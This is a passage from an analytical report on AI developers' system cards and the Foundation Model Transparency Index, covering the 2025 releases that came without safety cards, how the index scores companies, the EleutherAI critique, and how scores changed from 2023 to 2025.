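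Anthropic shows the same imbalance. It publishes some of the longest safety documents in the industry, but it scored close to zero on training data and other inputs in the 2025 Index. Specific facts about its training data sometimes appear as corrections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. Anthropic later corrected this to say that it had trained on a reshuffled mixture that included the public test set. The scores in the card came from separate puzzles that Anthropic had not used for training, but the correction matters to anyone who tests Claude on the public puzzles, because the model may already have seen them.

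Two features of the 2018 template have also faded. Mitchell and colleagues wanted results for different groups of people, but in the parts of the Astra card on harmful requests, attacks and alignment, OpenAI breaks its results down by type of harm or attack. The main exception is users under 18. OpenAI's card also lacks some of the basic facts about the model that a card typically includes. Google's guide, *Explore a model card*, still lists the model's architecture and the hardware and software used in training among them.

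### Three missing cards in 2025

By 2025 people expected some kind of safety document with every major model and noticed when one was missing. Three well-known releases that year came without one, so it is possible to see who complained and whether the complaints had any effect.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model, without a model card. Google's model cards also cover some safety testing. In early April the news site TechCrunch asked why there was no card. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, said Google had tested the model's safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available.

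Google published a six-page card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Policy researchers outside the company complained that it was thin, especially on dangerous capabilities, and Google added more at the end of the month. The model became generally available in June, so the card came out about two months earlier than Doshi's answer had implied, which suggests that complaints sped up its publication.

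At the end of August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking a safety commitment it had made to governments. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The card had already been public for four months, so the letter can't have prompted it, but it may have made Google more careful about later releases.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Some former staff and policy researchers objected. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, pointed out that system cards are voluntary but that the company had presented them as central to its accountability.

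OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it was not a frontier model. The argument had some merit, since the company already had more capable models, and a model that adds no new danger arguably needs a shorter document. But GPT-4.1 was better at programming than many of OpenAI's earlier models, and OpenAI itself decided which models counted as frontier models. On 14 May, a month after first releasing GPT-4.1, the company added it to ChatGPT and launched a web page with safety test results for several models, including GPT-4.1. It still had not published a system card for the model.

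Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without publishing any safety testing. Researchers at rival developers made the best-known complaints. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission reckless and said it broke with the practice of other major developers, and Boaz Barak of OpenAI criticised it in similar terms. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a short model card on 20 August, 42 days after the release.

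Competitors' employees have an interest in making xAI look bad, but they also know better than most people what a developer could easily publish. Their complaints probably helped prompt xAI to publish its card. The European Union's new rules for general-purpose AI may also have contributed, since xAI had agreed to the safety chapter of the accompanying code of practice at the end of July, three weeks before the card appeared.

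Journalists and rivals seem to have had the most immediate effect in these three cases, and legislators the least. Outside researchers mattered mainly as critics whom reporters could quote. The Index played no visible part, since its team published nothing new between May 2024 and December 2025. The critics mostly cited the companies' own promises and common practice among developers, and many wanted results of dangerous-capability tests, which the 2018 template does not cover.

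Three cases can't support a much stronger conclusion. They are also the ones people complained about, and a fuller study would need to cover missing documents that nobody noticed. The GPT-4.1 case also shows that the pressure could achieve little when a company had a tolerable excuse.

In 2026, the disputes and corrections in these sources are about what cards contain rather than missing cards. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's much longer ones. So Anthropic's cards have become a standard for judging its competitors', although a longer card is not necessarily more honest.

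OpenAI has revised the Astra card several times since publishing it on 3 September. On 9 September, the company explained which alignment tests it had built after training the model, and added that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. It also removed a chart it thought was confusing. On 22 September, it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had set up the original tests incorrectly. The company did not say who, if anyone, had asked for the changes.

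The caveat about the alignment tests is in the full card but not in the seven-point safety overview, where OpenAI states without qualification that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor.

OpenAI also added an appendix to the Astra card on 22 September for two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. This is a reasonable answer to the problem GPT-4.1 raised, because users can find some information about their model without the company having to write a full card for each member of a family.

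### Enlarged template or company product

System cards can be read as a much enlarged version of the 2018 model card template. OpenAI based its GPT-2 card on Mitchell and colleagues' paper and credited the same paper in its GPT-4 card, and Meta's researchers named model cards as one of the forerunners of their work.

However, most of the people behind these documents worked for AI developers. Google staff wrote most of the model card paper, Meta staff proposed the system card, and OpenAI staff turned it into a safety report. This history also can't show that OpenAI would have published nothing without the model card paper.

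The other reading is that developers borrowed a respectable name for a document of their own design, and the contents mostly support this. The parts that grew (dangerous capabilities, alignment, safeguards) follow the companies' own frameworks, while the parts that "Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2018) emphasized most, such as results for different groups of people, have shrunk. The sections on training data would also have grown if developers had followed the paper's template, but they did not.

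The name "system card", borrowed from model cards, helped turn a one-off report into something people expect with every release. Some of that expectation goes back to the model card paper, but more probably comes from OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly publishing these reports.

Outsiders have influenced the newer parts of system cards more directly, by testing models. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources, and concluded that it probably could not yet. UK AISI designed the hacking exercise that produced some of the least flattering results in the Astra card. These organisations decided what to measure, which people who write a template can't do once a company starts filling it in.

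Developers still control the testers' access, however. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, and saw the model's reasoning on only two of them.

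## How the Foundation Model Transparency Index scores a company

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores a company on what it has disclosed in writing, so the scorers don't need access to its model, as outside testers do. The index consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about the company and its leading model. The company earns one point for each question the scorers answer with a yes.

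Each edition follows roughly the same steps. The team settles the questions, chooses the companies and one model for each, gathers information, scores it, hears the companies' objections and publishes the result. The 2025 edition took a year.

### The hundred questions

For the first edition, in October 2023, Bommasani and colleagues drew the questions from earlier research and public debate, and consulted outside researchers on the final list. They sorted the questions into three domains, covering what goes into a model, the model itself, and what happens after its release. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same questions in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* so that they could compare scores directly. For 2025, Wan and colleagues kept nine questions unchanged, derived 36 from old ones and added 55 new ones. The Index's advisory board and other AI researchers reviewed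 the new list.

| Domain | 2023 and 2024 | 2025 | Subjects in 2025, with the number of questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upstream | 32 | 34 | Acquiring data (12), processing it (3) and its properties (5); computing power (9); training methods (3); cost and staff structure (2) |
| Model | 33 | 30 | Model information (4), access (4), capabilities (4), risks (5), safeguards in the model (5), release (8) |
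| Downstream | 35 | 36 | Usage data (5), impact (7), monitoring after release (7), rules for the model's behaviour (4), safeguards in products (5), rules for users (5), accountability (3) |

Every question counts equally, so a topic's weight depends on how many questions the team wrote about it. In the 2025 index, a company can earn nine points for disclosures about computing power but only one for letting the public download its model's weights. Water use counts as much as the size of the training data. No weighting is correct, and equal weighting at least makes the choice easy to see, but another team could reasonably have ranked the companies differently using the same facts.

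In 2025, the team narrowed some questions after talking to companies, which had disclosed nothing on several topics. For example, it now asks for the five largest sources of licensed data instead of every source. It also added subjects that had become more important since 2023, such as synthetic data (training material that another model generates) and protection for whistleblowers. The team moved a few questions between domains, so even the domain totals are hard to compare between 2023 and 2025. The question about a log of changes to the model, for example, moved from the downstream domain to the model domain.

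### One question, before and after 2025

One criterion in 2023 and 2024 was whether the company had described its model's capabilities. The team gave a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities". Wan and colleagues later decided that this rewarded useless answers, such as describing a language model as capable of "text generation", which is true of every language model.

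The 2025 version concerns post-training, when a developer takes a model that has already learned from a large amount of text and trains it further to be good at particular things. A company earns the point only if it lists the capabilities it specifically optimised for at that stage. Three invented statements about a chatbot would score as follows under the two criteria.

| Statement | 2023 and 2024 | 2025 |
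| --- | --- | --- |
| "This is our most powerful model yet." | No point | No point |
| "Our model can generate text and answer questions." | Point | No point |
| "After initial training, we trained the model further to write Python code, solve algebra problems and summarise contracts." | Point | Point |

The third statement is much more useful to a law firm, which learns from it that the developer has worked on contracts, though not whether the work succeeded. The team asks separately whether the developer tested the model's capabilities before release and published the results, and whether it released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests.

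### Choosing companies and models

In 2023 the team chose ten companies that had built influential models, looking for variety in size, type of model and release strategy. It left out some East Asian developers that it considered important, often because they published too little for the team to attempt a score. This leaves a gap in the index, since some of the most secretive developers avoided a low score.

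In 2024 the team approached 19 companies and scored only the 14 that agreed to submit reports. Cohere and Inflection, which had received scores in 2023, declined.

In 2025 the team approached 23 companies and only seven submitted reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. Companies could previously avoid a score by declining, but this time the team also scored six that had not submitted reports, choosing them for their importance: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia declined and were not scored. One company that declined did not consider itself an AI developer, and another was too busy. A third thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers that year all sell to businesses.

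The team scores each company on one "flagship" model. In 2023 the team picked the model. In 2024 it let companies pick, asking them to consider the model's cost, capabilities and effect on society, and in 2025 participating companies chose in consultation with the team. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that a company might choose its most transparent model instead of its most important one, and that they couldn't see enough of a company's operations to check.

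The choice of model can matter a good deal. In 2024 Mistral chose Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone can download. In 2025 Mistral submitted no report, and the team scored it on Medium 3, which customers can use only through an API.

### From public search to company reports

In 2023 the researchers looked for the answers themselves. They used only information that the developers had made public by 15 September, so in principle anyone could repeat the search. They gave a point only if the developer had stated the relevant fact or pointed to it.

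In 2024 the team changed its method and asked each company to submit a report answering all 100 questions. Information about a model is scattered across papers, web pages and policies, so the researchers might have missed some of it in their own search. What they found often answered a question only indirectly, so they had to rely more on their own judgement. The search also took a lot of work and did not prompt companies to publish anything new. In their reports, companies could include information that had not been public, which the team then published.

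However, the new method could miss disclosures. In 2023 the researchers had sometimes found a disclosure that the company itself had not thought good enough for a point. In 2024, if a company reported no disclosure for an indicator, they scored it zero, assuming that companies know their own documents best.

In 2025, the seven participating companies had four weeks to write their reports, and up to two more if they asked. The team wrote the reports for the other six, using company websites, model cards, technical papers and documents that the companies had sent to regulators. A Chinese-speaking member of the team handled the documents that Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published in English.

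An AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 searched the same kinds of sources for the same six companies, and Wan and colleagues compared its findings with their own. For each company, on average, the agent missed information the researchers had found on eight questions and found additional information on 13. It did best on the downstream questions, where the facts are scattered over many pages, and worse on the upstream ones, which require close reading of a few technical documents.

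The agent also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so the researchers reviewed every item before using it. Anthropic was one of the six companies, so its own model helped look for evidence about it. This is probably harmless because people also searched for evidence and reviewed what the agent found, but the researchers could easily have checked by running a second agent built on a competitor's model.

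### Two scorers and a reply

Once the team has the information, two members independently decide whether the company has earned each point. If they disagree, they discuss it and settle on one answer. In 2023, they recorded a source and a written justification with every score.

| Edition | Companies | Who compiled the information | Decisions | Initial disagreements | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
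| October 2023 | 10 | The Index team | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% |
| May 2024 | 14 | The companies | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies; the team for six | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% |

The scorers' raw agreement rate of 85.2% slightly overstates their consistency, because two people who guess will often agree by luck. The average score in 2023 was 37, so imagine two scorers who each award points at random in 37% of cases. They would both award a point 14% of the time (0.37 × 0.37) and both withhold it 40% of the time (0.63 × 0.63), so they would agree in about 53% of cases. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much of the gap between chance agreement and perfect agreement the scorers closed. Here it is roughly (0.852 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53), or about 0.68. The team reported 0.67, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement.

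These are good figures for this kind of judgement, but they still mean that the two scorers disagreed on about 15 points per company in the first two editions and about 11 in the third. Many of these disagreements would cancel out in a company's total, but a gap of one or two points between companies, such as the one between OpenAI and Stability AI in 2023, still doesn't mean much. If both scorers overlook the same document, they will agree on the wrong answer.

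The companies then see their scores and can object. In 2023 they had two weeks to do so, and could cite only information that was public on the September cut-off date. All ten replied, and eight of them contested an average of 8.75 scores each, which raised their totals by an average of 1.25 points.

By 2025 companies' replies had become a much bigger part of the process. After emails and video calls, companies corrected or expanded their answers on an average of 18.9 questions, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Part of a company's final score therefore depends on how much effort its staff put in at this stage.

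The team publishes its scores and the reasons for them. Since 2024 it has also published a transparency report for each company, which the company checks before release. In 2024 the team recorded disclosures it found useful but insufficient for a point, so readers can disagree with the threshold as well as the total.

The 2023 and 2024 papers list ties between several of the researchers and the companies they assess. Percy Liang did postdoctoral work at Google in 2011–12, consulted for Microsoft until May 2023 and co-founded the AI company Together AI. The index first scored Microsoft a year after he stopped consulting for it. Sayash Kapoor worked at Meta until December 2020. Shayne Longpre was a student researcher at Google in 2022 and contributed to Cohere's non-profit research group.

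Longpre and Rishi Bommasani had also contributed to BigScience, the collaboration behind BLOOMZ, which the team used to score Hugging Face in 2023. That year Longpre worked on projects linked to BigCode, whose StarCoder model got the top score in 2024. These ties don't show that anyone scored unfairly, and readers can check the published justifications for the scores. But the field is small, and the people who know enough to score these companies have often worked with them.

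### What a point does not show

A company gets a point for making a statement that meets the criterion. The scorers don't verify that the statement is true, and usually couldn't, because the evidence is inside the company.

A point also doesn't mean that the disclosure is complete. A company that names its five largest sources of licensed data may have fifty. Because the scoring is all or nothing, a company that barely meets a criterion gets the same point as one that publishes ten careful pages. In 2023 and 2024 the team also scored leniently on purpose, usually giving a full point to a disclosure that seemed to deserve half.

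A score of zero can also cover different kinds of response. When AI21 Labs was asked in 2024 about the people who had created its training data, it answered that most internet users come from industrialised countries and tend to be wealthier, younger and male. This reasonably earned no point, since it describes the internet rather than the company's data, but companies that wrote nothing got the same zero.

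In 2023 the team generally gave a point to a developer that stated plainly that it did not do something, such as collect feedback from users. This is reasonable, because a clear no is informative. In its limitations section, the 2023 paper gives a broader version of the rule, under which a company can earn a point by stating that it does not *share* the information. The scorers can't have applied that version consistently, because OpenAI openly refused to disclose GPT-4's training compute and still got a zero on that question.

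A point doesn't show that a model is safe, because the Index doesn't score conduct. A company with a harmless model gets no points for evaluating risks if it hasn't published any tests. In 2023 the team recommended using the Index together with other measures of how companies behave.

### The EleutherAI critique

Within weeks of the first edition, Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron published *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023) on the blog of EleutherAI, a group that builds open AI models. They disclosed that they had worked on BLOOMZ or belonged to institutions that had.

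Their main objection is that the Index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. Researchers make a model once, describe it in a paper and perhaps let others download it, whereas a company runs a hosted service such as ChatGPT continuously under its own terms of service. Many of the 2023 questions make sense only for a service, such as whether users can appeal a penalty for breaking the rules.

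BLOOMZ lost points for not disclosing what share of its applications fell into each sector of the economy. Its makers could not know this, since anyone could download the model and use it privately. The critics thought monitoring users to find out would be a serious breach of trust. They counted more than ten questions that did not apply to BLOOMZ.

They also argued that the scoring undervalued what researchers mean by transparency, which is releasing the model, its data and the tests. By their count, access to weights and training data was worth three points out of 100. The Index team told them that releasing weights helped a company on six questions. The critics checked and found that GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned the point on five of the six. (They had first overlooked the sixth, and corrected their post.)

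GPT-4's score for training methods illustrates their concern. OpenAI earned two of the four points, for describing the stages of training and the objective of each, though its report gave only a bare outline. A researcher trying to reproduce GPT-4, or even to understand how it differed from its rivals, would have learned almost nothing from it.

Another of EleutherAI's arguments is less convincing. The group compared a developer that writes at length about possible harms to a gun company that hands out pamphlets about firearm injuries, which may be good practice but doesn't make the company more transparent. The comparison holds for general warnings but not for test results on a particular model, which tell buyers something about the product they could not otherwise know.

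The critics also alleged factual errors. The team had marked BLOOMZ as not disclosing who owned the computers used in training, although the BLOOMZ paper names the owner. The team had also marked the model down on its data, though its model card links to detailed documentation, and for lacking rules on permitted uses, which its licence contains. The critics scored BLOOMZ at 85, compared with the team's 53.

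The 32-point difference is far too large to be ordinary disagreement between scorers, but not all of it reflects mistakes. Some of it comes from documents the team apparently missed, and some from disputes about whether a licence should count as a usage policy. Another reason for caution is that people close to the project did the rescoring. But Hugging Face was among the eight companies that contested their 2023 scores, so either the errors survived a round of corrections or the company missed them too.

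### Gaming, and the team's answers

When a score is public, people may try to improve the score instead of the thing it measures, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The critics predicted that companies would hire staff to write documents that answered each question without saying anything of value. They called this "pay-to-win" and expected it to favour large companies. They also worried that companies would use the Index as a checklist for transparency-washing, which means publishing harmless information to look responsible and avoid closer scrutiny.

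Bommasani and colleagues had warned in the 2023 paper that a company might game the Index by adding trivial details on the easier questions, or by explaining why it would not share something. On transparency-washing, they accepted that disclosure alone would not change a company's incentives and that companies could use it to water down regulation. They still thought that transparency rules might suit a young industry better than stricter ones, which could hurt small and open developers most.

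EleutherAI complained that the paper raises these objections and then ignores them. That is partly fair, because admitting a weakness doesn't fix it, and few people who see the rankings in a newspaper will read the paper's limitations section. But the prediction about large companies has not held up so far. In 2025 two start-ups, Writer and AI21 Labs, scored well ahead of Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. The part about effort has held up better, since Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team.

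### What the redesign fixed

The 2025 redesign met several of the objections, whether or not the critique prompted it. The stricter question about capabilities removed one way of earning a point with empty words. The team now counts a test as reproducible only if the company publishes its code and prompts. The team also dropped a question about government inquiries that the critics had called unfair to developers that had received none, and merged the questions on "trustworthiness", which had no agreed test, into those on risk.

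Company reports largely solve the problem of missed documents for the companies that submit them. For the rest, the AI agent's results suggest that the critics had a point. The human searchers had missed information about all six companies, though some of it may not have changed a score.

Other objections still apply. Releasing a model's weights still earns one point directly. The team still asks how a company detects text or images that its model has produced, although critics had pointed out that reliable detectors for text did not exist. The score is still a single number without a margin of error, and each question is still scored yes or no. In 2024 several companies asked the team to mark some questions "not applicable" to their type of business, and the team replied that its yes-or-no scoring did not allow this.

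The critics' main objection was that the Index was really about corporations, and that its makers should say so if that was the intention. Wan and colleagues now describe it as a way to measure the transparency of AI companies, and ask for an organisation chart, a roadmap of future models and a policy on whistleblowers. This company focus is roughly the opposite of what the critics wanted. The new description is more honest, but the Index is less useful to someone who wants to know which models researchers can study.

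One fix to the scoring may have given companies a new way to game it. EleutherAI had objected that a developer renting computers from a cloud company may not know how much energy its training used. The team now gives the point if the developer says it lacks the figure and names the company that has it. That is fair to a small developer. But the 2025 index has separate questions about energy, carbon emissions and water, so a company could apparently earn three points by naming its cloud provider, without publishing any figures.

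## How the scores moved from 2023 to 2025

Outside researchers can take credit for increasing disclosure only if disclosure rose. The Index is the main evidence on whether it did, since most other multi-year figures on AI companies concern money or test results.

The average score was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 57.93 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025. Wan and colleagues give the last figure as 40 in their abstract, as does the team's own summary, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Bommasani and colleagues round it to 41 on the Index's website.

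The average score rose in 2024 and had lost most of that gain by the end of 2025. The rise reflected a real, though uneven, increase in disclosure. The fall is harder to interpret, because the average dropped by 17 points while the companies that the team scored in both years dropped by about six.

The December 2025 scores are apparently still the latest, since the Transparency Index's website presented that edition as current at the end of July 2026 and no newer one seems to have come out since then. Some coverage suggests otherwise because the 2026 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index, a yearly survey of the whole field, repeated the transparency scores. For example, Foxxe Labs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026) says the score collapsed from 58 "last year" to 40 in 2026, although those figures date from May 2024 and December 2025. A blog post by the company Secure Privacy says scores fell below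 their starting level, but the average was still almost four points above the 2023 figure.

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is a separate review, not a new edition of the Index, though it also covers 13 organisations. It examines only what they publish about a model's effects after release, such as how people use it and what has gone wrong, and it found uneven progress.

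### Why the average fell by 17 points

The team scored 14 companies in 2024 and 13 in 2025, but only nine were the same. Adept, Aleph Alpha, Microsoft, Stability AI and the BigCode project left the index, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined. BigCode, which Hugging Face and ServiceNow ran together, had the top score in 2024, at 85.

The published scores are enough to work out how much each change in the list contributed.

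| Step | Average | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 14 companies, 2024 | 57.9 | |
| Remove the five that left | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| Same nine companies, 2025 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| Add the four newcomers | 40.7 | −8.5 |

About half of the fall therefore came from adding four companies that averaged 21.5 points, and only about a third from the nine that the team had scored before. The newcomers' low scores matter because any description of the industry in 2025 should include important developers like DeepSeek and xAI. But there is no reason to think these companies were more open in 2024. The team asked xAI for a report that year and did not get one, so it left the company out of the average.

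### The scores company by company

The table lists every developer the team scored in 2025. Several of the earlier scores were calculated by adding or subtracting the changes the team published.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
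| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | – |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | – |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | – |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | – |

The 2025 paper gives inconsistent scores for Anthropic and Meta. They are 43 and 28 in a passage on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but 46 and 31 elsewhere. One sentence also gives Meta's fall since 2024 as 23 points, which is its fall since 2023.

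The higher pair of scores, 46 for Anthropic and 31 for Meta, is almost certainly right. Those scores produce the printed average of 40.69, while 43 and 28 would give 40.23. The paper also lists how many of the 100 questions any two companies scored the same on. IBM, which scored 95, matches Meta on 36 questions, but they could match on at most 33 if Meta had scored 28. OpenAI scored 35, and Anthropic earned all but two of the same points. The two companies differ on 15 questions, so Anthropic must have earned 13 points that OpenAI didn't, which brings its total to 46.

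Using the lower pair would take one point off the 2025 average of the six companies that appear in all three editions, and would not change any conclusions here. Wan and colleagues published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, and that is the version to cite for an individual company's score.

### Comparing the same companies

A fixed panel keeps the same companies from one edition to the next, so its average isn't affected by companies joining or leaving, though new questions can still affect it. Except in the first row, these averages are calculated from the company scores above.

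| Panel | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone scored that year | 37.0 | 57.9 | 40.7 |
| Nine companies in both 2024 and 2025 | – | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| The same nine without IBM and Writer | – | 54.0 | 39.4 |
| Seven that wrote their own reports in both 2024 and 2025 | – | 56.0 | 54.1 |
| Six companies in all three editions | 35.8 | 53.8 | 43.0 |
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | 44.5 | 51.8 | 38.3 |

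The team used the same 100 questions and thresholds in 2023 and 2024, so those scores are easier to compare with each other than with the 2025 scores. The eight companies scored in both years gained 19 points on average. Companies new in 2024 averaged 57.5, about a point less than the returning companies, so the change in which companies were scored explains little of the rise.

However, the companies supplied the information themselves in 2024, so some of the gain could come from disclosures the team had missed in its own 2023 search.

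Three of the companies had the same model scored both times, so a new model can't explain their gains. AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75 for Jurassic-2, Meta from 54 to 60 for Llama 2, and OpenAI from 48 to 49 for GPT-4. Roughly half of AI21 Labs' 75 points rested on newly published information. According to Bommasani and colleagues, OpenAI's only change was to explain that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because the tool was inaccurate, and that its commitments on detection covered only sound and images.

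The six companies in all three editions gained a total of 108 points in 2024, and AI21 Labs and Amazon accounted for 79 of them. The other four (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) gained about seven points each on average. So disclosure rose in 2024, but the companies behind the best-known models contributed fairly little of the increase.

These four companies' average score was about six points lower in 2025 than in 2023, while AI21 Labs gained 41 points and Amazon gained 27. The six-company average rose only because of those two. Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores of the six in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

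In the nine-company panel, scores fell at seven companies, but IBM and Writer gained enough to hide most of that decline in the average here too. The median, which a couple of very high scores can't distort, fell from 55 to 41.

### The effect of who writes the report

All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Among all companies in the 2025 edition, those that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the rest averaged 25.

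Part of this gap comes from the method. A company can disclose its organisation chart on the form, but a researcher is unlikely to find one online. Wan and colleagues found that on 59% of the questions about training and other inputs, only companies that had written their own reports scored. The figure was 17% for questions about the model and 22% for questions about its use and effects.

The companies that skipped the form may also be less open in general. To test this, Wan and colleagues compared scores on six questions that anyone can check, such as whether the company has published its terms of use or a log of changes to the model. Companies that had written their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the one in the total scores.

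Among the seven companies that filled in the form both times, the average fell by only about two points, from 56.0 to 54.1, because gains by IBM and Writer offset an average drop of 12 points at the other five. Given those drops, it goes too far to attribute most of the decline among the nine to companies no longer taking part. Refusing the form is also arguably a retreat from disclosure. The share of contacted companies that sent in reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

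Anthropic is a borderline case. It wrote no report, but its staff discussed the scores with the team at length. Wan and colleagues say they can't tell whether the company put in more or less effort than the year before.

### What new questions do to a score

The largest problem with all of these panels is that only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same in 2025, so a company that disclosed exactly as much in 2025 as in 2024 could have received quite a different score.

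The team made some questions stricter and others more lenient, but the new version was probably harder overall, since they wanted to stop rewarding vague answers. If so, some of the six-point fall among the nine companies reflects the harder questions rather than less disclosure. Stanford HAI gives a similar caveat about the averages, but its headline is simply that transparency is declining.

IBM's score of 95 suggests that the questions were at least answerable. The company told the team that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, of which $4 million went on processing data, $2 million on experiments to find good settings, $2 million on the final training run and $2 million on further training. It was the only company to give outsiders access to its training data and to describe the data well enough for them to reproduce it.

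Some of the 31 points that IBM gained may also reflect a better understanding of what the scorers wanted. In 2025 the team gave companies a sample answer to each question for the first time, and Wan and colleagues note that almost every IBM answer follows the sample's format. A standard format makes companies easier to compare, and following it doesn't mean the content is weak. The safety test results that Wan and colleagues quote from IBM's report are for Granite 3.0, although the team was assessing Granite 3.3.

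Granite is also small and cheap by industry standards, so IBM probably had less to lose than OpenAI or Google by revealing how it was made.

### Disclosures that companies stopped making

To account for the changed questions, Wan and colleagues looked at the same companies' answers to the nine questions that stayed the same. They give examples rather than a count, so their evidence shows that companies stopped disclosing some things but not how often this happened.

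| Company and subject | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI21 Labs, size of the training data | 1.2 trillion tokens (Jurassic-2) | Not disclosed (Jamba 1.6) |
| OpenAI, who provided the computers | Microsoft Azure (GPT-4) | Not disclosed (o3) |
| Meta, training hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips (Llama 2) | 7.38 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, but not how many chips (Llama 4) |
| Amazon, changes of version | Numbered versions, with notice and time to switch (Titan) | No public policy, though its cloud service labels each model with a stage in its life cycle (Nova) |
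| Mistral, model weights | Anyone can download them (Mistral 7B) | Closed (Medium 3) |

In all five cases, the company had published the information for an old product but did not publish it for the newer model it was answering about. The old figure may still be available, but it becomes less useful as customers move to the new model.

The OpenAI case is a small one, but naming a cloud provider is about the easiest training disclosure in the Index, and nine of the 13 companies made it in 2025. Wan and colleagues also compare what OpenAI wrote about enforcing its rules for users. In the GPT-4 system card, the company described a mix of human reviewers and automated classifiers, with penalties ranging from warnings to bans. In the o3 card, they found little more than a remark that the model can refuse to make an image if a request seems to break the rules.

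In 2025 AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its data. It also stopped disclosing the computing power used to train its model (6 × 10²³ operations in its 2024 disclosure), the electricity (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours) and the carbon emissions (200 to 300 tonnes), and instead referred readers to the sustainability programmes of its cloud providers. It replaced an exact count of two types of chip with "about 1,500 processors", though it didn't lose a point for this. Yet it became more open about where its data came from, earning 11 of the 12 points for explaining how it acquired the data, more than anyone except IBM.

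Meta's answer about hardware is the weakest example of a retreat. Readers can tell little about the size of a training run from the number of chips unless they also know how long the chips ran. Total chip-hours and the type of chip are arguably more useful, because anyone can multiply 7.38 million hours by the H100's maximum power of 700 watts to get about 5 million kilowatt-hours for the chips alone. Meta also published an estimate of training emissions (1,999 tonnes) and claimed that its clean energy purchases had reduced the net figure to zero.

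In other areas, Meta clearly disclosed less. It published a long technical report for Llama 2, which included the kinds of dangerous requests the model should refuse, but no technical report for Llama 4. It also lost points it had earned for describing the stages of training and the instructions it gave to people who wrote training data.

Mistral's score for training and other inputs fell from 15 to zero. Mistral chose which model was scored in 2024, but the index team chose it in 2025, so part of the drop may come from the choice of model rather than a change in the company's disclosure habits.

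Some companies now say that they are withholding information. Google did so on 30 of the 100 questions and Amazon on 33. Anthropic repeated one sentence on 27, saying that the information is proprietary and that secrecy protects its competitive advantage. Google gave more specific reasons, such as the risk that attackers could plant harmful material in its training data if they knew the sources. An explicit refusal earns no more points than a blank in these cases, but it shows readers that the company chose not to answer rather than overlooked the question.

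### Safety reporting and training details

The total score doesn't show how greatly companies differ in what they disclose. The table gives the share of points that four companies earned in eight of the subject areas in 2025, next to the average for all 13 companies.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | DeepSeek | All 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the company acquired its data | 8% | 25% | 33% | 17% | 31% |
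| Size and make-up of the data | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 15% |
| Computing power | 0% | 0% | 22% | 44% | 26% |
| Basic facts about the model | 0% | 25% | 75% | 75% | 38% |
| Risks | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 32% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 37% |
| Monitoring after release | 71% | 57% | 29% | 0% | 43% |
| How people use the model | 20% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

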